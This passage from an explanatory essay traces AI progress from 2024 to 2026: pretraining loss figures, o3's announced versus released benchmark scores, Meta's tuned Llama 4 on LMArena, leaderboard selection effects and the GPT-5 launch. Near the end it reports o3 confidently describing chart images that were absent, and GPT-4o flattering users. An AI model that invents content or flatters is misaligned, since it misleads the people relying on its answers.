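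*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a March 2025 paper by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, reported a stronger result. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to play a young, internet-savvy character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. Without the character, GPT-4.5 reached 36%, so much of the effect came from the instructions. GPT-4o, also without the character, reached 21%. GPT-4.5 could sound like a person, but that didn't make it preferable for most of what people use a chatbot for.

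### What the loss figures showed in 2026

For a year and a half, outsiders argued about pretraining without seeing the models' loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Two weeks later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

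His comparison of OpenAI's models speaks directly to GPT-4.5. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), sets out the numbers, with capability measured on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 (reasoning model, April 2025) | 0.902 | 149 |

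A loss of 0.904 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 40.5% on (geometric) average, and 0.876 means about 41.6%. So GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than any earlier OpenAI model. It also scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o in capability, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a "nothing burger". But o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no visible change in loss, and o3 scored 22 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

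This supports OpenAI's reply that there was more than one thing to scale. Reasoning training brought larger gains in those two years than GPT-4.5's extra pretraining did, and customers paid far less for it. Cost may also explain why OpenAI didn't turn its largest model into a reasoning model. Reinforcement learning uses many attempts at each problem, so a model that is expensive to run is also expensive to train this way.

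The table needs careful reading. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the two companies measure loss on different data and that the capability scores come from different test settings, so 0.279 and 0.904 can't be compared with each other. Kaplan was also responding to Pachocki's proposal that laboratories agree limits based partly on loss, and argued that loss alone would be a bad basis. GPT-4.5 and o3 fit his argument well because a cap on loss would stop the weaker model and let the stronger one through. His purpose doesn't make the numbers wrong, but he was bound to choose cases where loss and ability diverge.

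Pretraining reached something like a plateau in OpenAI's released models. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time therefore came from training after pretraining, which supports Marcus's narrow claim fairly well.

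But pretraining had not hit a lasting wall. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes this as confirmation that pretraining had never stopped working and had only become boring next to reinforcement learning. This is broadly right, though a little generous to 2023–2025, when very little of the improvement reached released models. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, but an artefact would have to be large to explain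 a sevenfold change.

The recovery doesn't support the original hope that performance would follow from size, either. According to Kaplan, most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from improvements in algorithms, meaning changes such as better data or training methods that produce a better model with the same amount of computing. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and Kaplan now thinks total training computation is a much poorer guide to ability than loss is. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, for generating data and for reinforcement learning. Computing power therefore still mattered, but mostly not in the way people had expected when they waited for a GPT-4 ten times bigger.

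Newspapers were accurately reporting Orion's troubles in the same months that AI progress, by one measure, sped up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a pseudonymous writer's running page of notes that was still being updated in late 2026, finds one clear break in the Epoch Capabilities Index, around the arrival of reasoning models. From mid-to-late 2024, the best scores rose about twice as fast as before, almost entirely because of OpenAI.

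## OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4, 2024–2025

OpenAI reported scores for the version of GPT-4.5 that it sold, but the headline scores in two other launches from the same months came from systems that the public never received. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its first reasoning model, o1, on 20 December 2024 and released a different version four months later. Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025 with a score from a specially tuned model that it did not release.

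### The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles

The most discussed o3 score came from ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the puzzle benchmarks that grew out of Chollet's work. The series tests whether a system can learn an unfamiliar rule from a few examples (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after". The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

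In one of the public training puzzles, the "before" grids show green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. The "after" grids are identical, except that the black cells inside the loops are yellow. Given a new grid, the solver must colour in only the enclosed cells. Most people see the rule almost at once, but a program that fills loops is useless on the next puzzle, which may be about counting shapes or continuing a pattern.

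Language models did badly at this. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Chollet reported o3's results on 100 puzzles kept off the internet in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024):

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within ARC Prize's budget | 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| About 172 times the computing power | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

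ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. Its dollar figures for o3 are estimates, because the model had no price yet, and they have changed a lot. ARC Prize first estimated that running the cheaper setting on 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, as the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) noted, but its table now gives $66,772. On the figures above, the expensive setting solved about 12 more puzzles out of 100, at roughly $38,000 for each extra one.

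Chollet could only guess how o3 worked, but the simplest way to use 1,024 attempts is to submit the most common answer. Suppose a model gets a puzzle right in 30% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time. Over 1,024 attempts, the right answer is almost certain to be the most common. Over six, there is a 42% chance that it appears at most once. A company can therefore raise its score by paying for more attempts, without improving the model.

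OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The test puzzles were different, so o3 had not seen the answers, but it had trained on puzzles in the same format. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Chollet added that a combination of low-compute entries to ARC Prize's contest could already score 81% on a separate private set.

### Why Chollet did not call it AGI

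The December scores set off talk that AGI had arrived or was close. Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks, but added, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet."

His main reason was that o3 still failed at very easy tasks. Even with the larger amount of computing power, it missed about 9% of the public puzzles, which people find straightforward. He was also preparing a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, and early tests suggested that o3 might score under 30% on it, while a smart person with no training would score over 95%. Chollet proposed that AGI will be here when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That standard is hard to meet, because a single kind of easy puzzle could keep a system from reaching it.

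Chollet also thought that o3 depended on examples of reasoning that human experts had labelled, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned board games by playing against itself. This part of his argument is weaker because he was guessing at OpenAI's methods.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, is a set of hundreds of original mathematics problems, most of them unpublished so that models cannot have seen the answers in training. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected that AI would be unable to solve the hardest ones for at least several years. Earlier models scored under 2%, and OpenAI announced just over 25% for o3, as Fortune (2025) reported. o3 also scored 96.7% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics contest, according to Willison's notes on the broadcast. GPT-4.5 scored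 36.7% on the same contest two months later.

OpenAI did not adequately explain o3's 25% score on FrontierMath. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out that OpenAI had announced two very different scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. He did not know how OpenAI got the higher one, which could have involved extreme computing power, extra tools or a majority vote over many attempts, but he was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model. The "under 2%" for earlier models was therefore a poor comparison for the 25%.

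OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark, though many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but a set of 50 that was still being prepared. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the partnership, and got it shortly before the o3 announcement.

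The evidence suggests that OpenAI did not train o3 on the answers, although it could in principle have done so. Glazer had the written reasoning from the high-scoring run of o3-mini, the smaller model that OpenAI announced alongside o3. The reasoning was extremely long, and the model kept catching its own mistakes and going back, which it would not need to do if it were reciting memorised answers.

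### The o3 that customers got

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. That day, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), "I think it is AGI, seriously." He dismissed benchmarks and told readers to ask the model lots of questions, then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He did not expect share prices to jump or society to change quickly, because people would take a long time to learn to use it. The next day, in a post quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics, but admitted that simple questions could trick it.

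Cowen's test does catch people who raise the standard every time a machine meets it. But its answer depends on each person's expectations, and a quiz across many topics suits a language model, which is trained on far more text than anyone alive has read. GPT-4 would have passed a fair part of it two years earlier. Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called the argument "half-assed" and complained that Cowen rarely mentions the sceptics, which is no evidence about o3 either way. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school and is quoted by Willison, took a position in between. He called o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 "Jagged AGI", superhuman at many tasks but so unreliable at others that people need expertise to know which are which. His description fits o3 better than either side's did, though it leaves the definition of AGI as loose as before.

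The independent results arrived within a week. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported Epoch AI's figures of 18 April, and ARC Prize published its own four days later in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Benchmark | o3 as announced | o3 as released |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% (low effort), 53% (medium) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Chollet's guess: under 30% | 1.9% (low effort), 2.9% (medium) |
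| FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% |

ARC Prize could not score o3 at its highest effort setting because the model often timed out or returned nothing. At that setting, o3 answered 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and got 82% of those right, or about 30. ARC Prize left the 82% off its leaderboard because the easy puzzles tended to come back first. If published, the figure could have appeared to confirm the December result.

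OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December system. It could also take in images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on the ARC puzzles, and gave customers less computing power per question than the December system had used. These changes are enough to explain the drop on ARC-AGI-1, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed.

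The set of FrontierMath problems had also changed, from the 180 OpenAI used to the 290 Epoch AI used. A quarter of 180 is 45, so if the larger set contained the smaller one, the December system would have scored about 16% (45 of 290) even if it had failed every added problem. In that case the new problems can't account for the whole fall to 10%. Epoch AI's other suggested explanations, that OpenAI used a stronger harness and more computing power per question, probably matter more. The lower of OpenAI's two December figures was 10% or less, about what Epoch AI measured in April, but the much higher one made the headlines.

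The released o3 was disappointing compared with the results OpenAI announced in December 2024. It was still a clear advance on ARC-AGI-1, where ARC Prize found that models using a single chain of thought clustered around 30%. Its advance on FrontierMath was less clear, since the smaller o3-mini and o4-mini both scored higher.

The optimists of December 2024 were wrong about o3 but mostly right about where scores were heading. By late 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 96%, according to Epoch AI's *o4-mini*. On a corrected version of FrontierMath, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

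### Llama 4 and LMArena

Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, launched Llama 4 with two models, Scout and Maverick, while a larger one, Behemoth, was still training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, advertised Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", in a post that Willison reproduced.

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, has no answer key. A visitor types any request, gets answers from two models without knowing which they are, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents, so LMArena fits a statistical model named after Bradley and Terry. Each AI model gets a score R, and the probability that A beats B, leaving ties aside, is

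P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A computer then finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. A 100-point lead means that voters prefer the stronger model about 64% of the time. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly. A 17-point lead means they prefer the stronger model only 52% of the time, but it can span several places in the ranking.

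The experimental version of Maverick ranked second on LMArena with 1417 points, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (Digital Watch, *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*). People who downloaded Maverick noticed that it wrote quite differently. In the battles LMArena later published, the version Meta had entered, which Meta described as "optimized for conversationality", gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025).

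In *Llama 4*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert called the results "fake" and thought that not releasing the winning model was a slight to Meta's users. Real voters did prefer those answers, so "fake" goes too far, but nobody could use the model that had earned the score. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry as experimental.

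LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles and said, in a statement that Willison reprints, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to please human voters. It also promised to tighten its rules and to rank the public version of Maverick, which entered the ranking in 32nd place a few days later. AINews' *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reported that it was well behind the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Neowin noted that rivals above it were months old.

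Some critics went further and accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark test sets, which Al-Dahle denied. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a company, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported. His account supports the complaint about LMArena but doesn't contradict Al-Dahle, because a company can enter its best model for each test without training any of them on the answers.

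### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Meta's tuned Maverick was one of many variants tested privately on LMArena. At the end of April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported, from an analysis of about 2 million LMArena battles, that Meta had tested 27 unnamed variants there in the run-up to Llama 4 and Google had tested 10 between January and March. Meta's total was 43 with the vision leaderboard included. A company could test many variants in private, publish the best score and withhold the others.

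Testing several variants and keeping only the best score inflates results even if the variants are identical, because each score includes some luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, or a typical error of about 11 points. The best of 27 such scores is on average about two typical errors above the true value, so the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 21 points too high.

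Singh and colleagues also tested two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Their simulation of the whole effect is less convincing because they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

They also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Most of the paper's lead researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena. They disclosed this, and it doesn't affect the argument about luck.

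LMArena, since renamed Arena, replied point by point. It objected that the simulation's result depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had picked arbitrarily, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It argued that the gain then disappears as the published model keeps collecting votes. That is true of the part of the gain that comes from luck. If a variant is selected with 21 lucky points after 1,000 votes, another 9,000 votes reduce that bonus to about 2. LMArena also correctly noted that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ, but a ranking still puts one above the other.

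LMArena countered the paper's 8.9% share for open-source models with its own figure of 40.9% for open models. The paper's figure covered only fully open-source models, and adding its 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. LMArena also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model. Singh and colleagues had reported that ArenaHard results closely track LMArena's, but that may not hold for a model trained on this kind of data.

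The main disagreement was over companies choosing the best of several variants that really differ. Fresh votes don't remove the resulting gain in score, and LMArena saw no reason to remove it, since choosing this way helps companies find their best models. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response skipped this point. He argued that letting companies hide their losing scores rewards gaming the leaderboard and conceals how good each company is at building useful models. Llama 4 supports his argument, because Meta did not choose to release the variant that voters liked best. That variant still reached second place, despite LMArena's policy of publishing scores only for publicly available models.

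### Changes in how scores are published

After the o3 preview, ARC Prize began requiring a cost next to each score, since a company can raise accuracy by spending more. In June 2025 it wrote, "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science" (ARC Prize). In November 2025 it announced ARC Prize Verified, a programme for certifying results.

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors and the public about sponsors from the start, and its FrontierMath pages now carry a notice of OpenAI's funding and access. It also publishes its test settings and a log of every change. According to the log, in November 2025 it raised the token limit per problem tenfold because models kept running out, then reran the leading models. The biggest correction came in June 2026, when Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* fixed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed similar,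 so the old percentages had understated what models could do, probably including o3.

LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly and to disclose that companies may test several variants before release. If a company tests more than 10 at once, LMArena labels the published score "provisional" until it receives 2,000 new votes. LMArena did not accept the demand by Singh and colleagues to publish every private score, so outsiders still can't see how many attempts a high score took.

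Companies still control the tables in their own announcements. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Fortune (2026) took snapshots of the page and found that the scores, including those of competitors, kept changing for hours. The score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on one test fell from 87.8% to 78% the same afternoon, then rose to 83% the next day. OpenAI had called changes between a draft and the final version normal, but these changes came after the page was public.

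## GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. Many people had expected it as early as November 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had probably meant to give the name to Orion, which it released as GPT-4.5 instead. By the summer of 2025, people expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Altman had tried to calm such hopes before GPT-4, but this time he raised them.

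### The build-up

Business Today's *Sam Altman says AI might one day solve questions even he can’t* (2025) retold a story from a podcast Altman recorded in July with the comedian Theo Von. Altman said he had given GPT-5 a question he did not understand, that it "answered it perfectly", and that he "felt useless relative to the AI". The story spread widely, although Altman was badly placed to judge the answer to a question he didn't understand. In the same conversation, according to Windows Central, he compared the model's development to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and spoke of scientists who look at what they have made and ask, "What have we done?"

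The day before the launch, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*, with no text. Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Teases OpenAI GPT-5 Release With Cryptic ‘Death Star’ Post* (2025) called the comparison "a little odd". He later told a Google employee that OpenAI were the rebels and Google was the Death Star, which few people had guessed.

The line people remembered from the launch was Altman's comparison of GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD. The BBC reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* that he told journalists GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student, while GPT-5 was the first to feel like "a PhD-level expert". On the livestream he promised "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" and called the model a "significant step along our path to AGI", according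 to Pique Newsmagazine, a Canadian weekly. A month earlier, Elon Musk had gone further, calling his company's new model, Grok 4, "better than PhD level in everything".

In a New York Times essay whose opening appears in RealClearMarkets' *The Fever Dream of Superintelligence Is Breaking* (2025), Marcus wrote that Altman had implied GPT-5 could be "tantamount to" AGI. Altman never said that outright, and he told reporters before the launch that the model still lacked something important, the ability to keep learning after its release. But Marcus defined AGI as an AI as smart and flexible as any human expert, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as like an expert in anything comes very close to that. Marcus's charge is therefore fair by his own definition, though not by one that requires continued learning.

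OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), made a claim that is easier to check. It said that GPT-5 with reasoning matched or beat experts in roughly half the cases on an internal test of professional tasks from more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics and sales. That is a strong result, but the experts did better in the other half, which contradicted the slogan OpenAI's chief executive used that day.

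### Launch week

The trouble began during the livestream, when OpenAI showed a bar chart of coding scores that gave GPT-5's 52.8% without reasoning a taller bar than o3's 69.1%. KnowTechie noted that the blog post had the correct chart, but jokes about the error had already spread. Altman called it a "mega chart screwup".

The next failure affected what people thought of the model. OpenAI sold several models under the name GPT-5. A quick one answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, handled the hard ones. A program called the router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. This was sensible because most users had never picked a model by hand, but it meant that the quality of GPT-5's answers depended on the router choosing well.

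The same coding scores show how much depended on those guesses. The reasoning model solved 74.9% of the tasks and the quick model 52.8%. If the router sends a share s of such tasks to the reasoning model, without regard to which ones the quick model could manage, the average success rate is

52.8 + 22.1·s,

and this is higher than o3's 69.1% only if s is above about 0.74. A programmer who had always chosen o3 would therefore get worse results from a router that recognised fewer than three-quarters of the hard questions, even with both models working as advertised.

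The router failed for part of the first day. Altman wrote on 8 August that "the autoswitcher broke" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison 2025). Meanwhile, people were testing GPT-5, which had been billed as a PhD-level expert, and posting its mistakes, including its answer that "blueberry" contains three b's. Many of them had probably been using the quick model without knowing it, because ChatGPT did not show which model had answered.

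Subscribers could select the reasoning model, but those on the $20-a-month Plus plan got only 200 messages a week with it, according to The Decoder, and they complained that the older reasoning models had together allowed far more. Altman raised the limit to 3,000 within days. OpenAI also let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*. This choice partly undid the idea of a single system.

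The loudest protest was over OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT on launch day. Willison found that the loss of GPT-4o, the former default, was the biggest complaint on the Reddit forum he was following. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes that called the change "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history". The poster said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring it back.

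OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter users less than GPT-4o did. In its tests, the share of flattering replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%, and the company acknowledged when it announced the model that such a reduction can make users less satisfied. Many users found GPT-5 cold. People asked for the weaker model because they liked its manner, so the revolt over GPT-4o is poor evidence of what GPT-5 could do.

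On 8 August Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o and, according to VentureBeat, called the rollout "a little more bumpy than we hoped for". A week later, he told reporters at a dinner that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" parts of it (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). He also said that developers' use of OpenAI's models had doubled in 48 hours, according to OODA Loop, and that ChatGPT was reaching record numbers of users every day. Those figures don't prove that the model was good, because people want to try a famous new product, but they don't suggest that users rejected it either. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

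### GPT-5 against GPT-4 and o3

On the day of the release, *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) quoted an AI researcher who expected the model to be better than earlier ones but called it "a disappointment relative to what people were expecting". The test results support both judgments. OpenAI itself ran the science and coding tests in the table, METR measured the time horizons, and ARC Prize ran the two puzzle benchmarks. Where GPT-4 has no score, the table gives the score of its 2024 successor, GPT-4o.

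| Test | GPT-4 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, first estimate | 5 minutes | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 17 min |
| Time horizon, revised in January 2026 | 3.5 minutes | 2 h 1 min | 3 h 34 min |
| GPQA (postgraduate science questions) | 35.7% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 30.8% (GPT-4o) | 69.1% | 74.9% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o) | 60.8% | 65.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0% (GPT-4o) | 6.5% | 9.9% |

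GPT-5 was an enormous change for people who had been using GPT-4 but a modest one for people who had been using o3, which was less than four months old. OpenAI had already released most of the improvement since GPT-4 in models with other names.

Epoch AI found that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, and that GPT-4's was 36 times as long as GPT-3's. The time horizon doubled about 4.6 times in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and about 5.2 times in the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Each doubling took a little over six months in both periods, so progress on this measure was about equally fast. With the revised figures in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger, at about 61 times, though METR did not measure GPT-3 again.

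Epoch AI chose benchmarks that were prominent in each period and on which the older model had struggled, and it calls its method naive. It had little choice, because by 2025 the leading models had saturated nearly every test on which GPT-3 had scored at all. Raw percentages also don't show how hard the last points are to gain, and the choice of tests affects the result. The time horizon avoids some of these problems, but it covers mostly software tasks.

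GPT-5 was also on trend compared with o3. On the first estimate, its time horizon was 47% longer than that of o3, which had come out not quite four months earlier. That is a doubling every six to seven months, in line with METR's long-run average of 196 days.

GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was the length of task it was expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down its results on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest. At an 80% success rate, the horizon falls to 26 minutes. The tasks were also tidy and automatically scored, and METR warned that performance was noticeably worse in messier settings. Agents could solve hour-long programming problems and still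 make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

OpenAI claimed the best coding score in the industry, by a narrow margin. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 74.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released two days earlier, and 59.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had run only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, because the other 23 did not work on its systems. GPT-5's score on all 500 could have been anywhere from 71% to 76%, depending on how many of the missing tasks it solved, so its 0.4-point lead over Claude is not meaningful. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* adds that GPT-5's work beat o3's 70% of the time in internal tests of website building, which is a clearer gain.

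Earlier models already scored so high on school mathematics that GPT-5 could not improve on them dramatically. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article in a newsletter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, gives scores of 94.6% for GPT-5 and 88.9% for o3 on the 2025 AIME contest. The contest has 30 questions, so the gap is less than two questions.

GPT-5 trailed Grok 4 on the ARC puzzles. The Decoder reported that Grok 4 scored about 68% on ARC-AGI-1 and roughly 16% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where it was well ahead of GPT-5. But Grok 4 was more expensive. It cost about $1 a puzzle on ARC-AGI-1, compared with $0.51 for GPT-5, and $2 to $4 a puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, several times as much as GPT-5.

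The largest improvement over o3 was in honesty, which none of these tests measure. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and put the questions to both models. o3 confidently described the missing images in 86.7% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 9%. With web search and reasoning on, GPT-5's answers to typical ChatGPT questions were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. These are OpenAI's own figures, and o3 was a weak baseline. Still, people who rely on such answers would probably notice this change more than a five-point gain on a coding benchmark.

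Specialists were unimpressed with GPT-5. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford collected the opinions of people with a record of judging models in their own fields. The mathematician Daniel Litt saw no noticeable improvement in mathematical work, and the election forecaster Jesse Richardson did not find the model good at forecasting elections. Wildeford's subtitle called GPT-5 a small step for intelligence and a giant leap for normal people, and usage figures support the second part. Altman said that in the days after the launch, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers doing so rose from 7% to 24%. Many people who called GPT-5 a small step had been using o3 for months, unlike most of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users.

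### A smaller training run

Each earlier GPT model was trained with far more computing power than the one before, roughly 100 times as much for each whole-number version. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations in pretraining to continue the pattern. OpenAI has not published the figures, but Epoch AI thinks it "very likely" that GPT-5 was trained with less computing power than GPT-4.5.

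Epoch AI explains the reversal with a rough calculation. Suppose a model the size of GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further, a 100-to-1 ratio that was normal until 2024. With the new reasoning methods, spending an extra $4 million to triple the later training improved a model at least as much as spending an extra $400 million to triple the pretraining. Epoch AI judged that with these methods a model with only $20 million of pretraining could match the larger one, for a total of $22 million instead of $202 million. The dollar amounts are illustrative, since the saving varies by benchmark.

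OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning on so large a model would have been expensive, and OpenAI had no time because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he thought OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster".

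Altman explained the choice by the cost of running the model. In a remark the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-5*, he said OpenAI could have made "another giant model" but didn't have enough chips to serve everyone who would have wanted to use it, so the company optimised for the cost of answering questions. GPT-5's prices fit this account. Developers paid $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so a request with 2,000 tokens in and 500 out cost 0.75 cents, a thirtieth of the price on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI doubts that this was the main reason, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then taught a small, cheap one to imitate it. The two explanations could both be true, and outsiders can't tell how much weight OpenAI gave to each.

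GPT-5 did not test whether a much bigger model would be much better, so it was no evidence for or against Altman's claim at the launch that the scaling laws "absolutely" still held (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and training was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, with most of it going to experiments.

Epoch AI also argued that this approach would soon lose its advantage. One estimate had laboratories increasing their later training tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending of $2 million would reach $200 million in eight months, and tripling it again would cost as much as tripling the pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more computing power than GPT-4.5.

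### The case that progress had stalled

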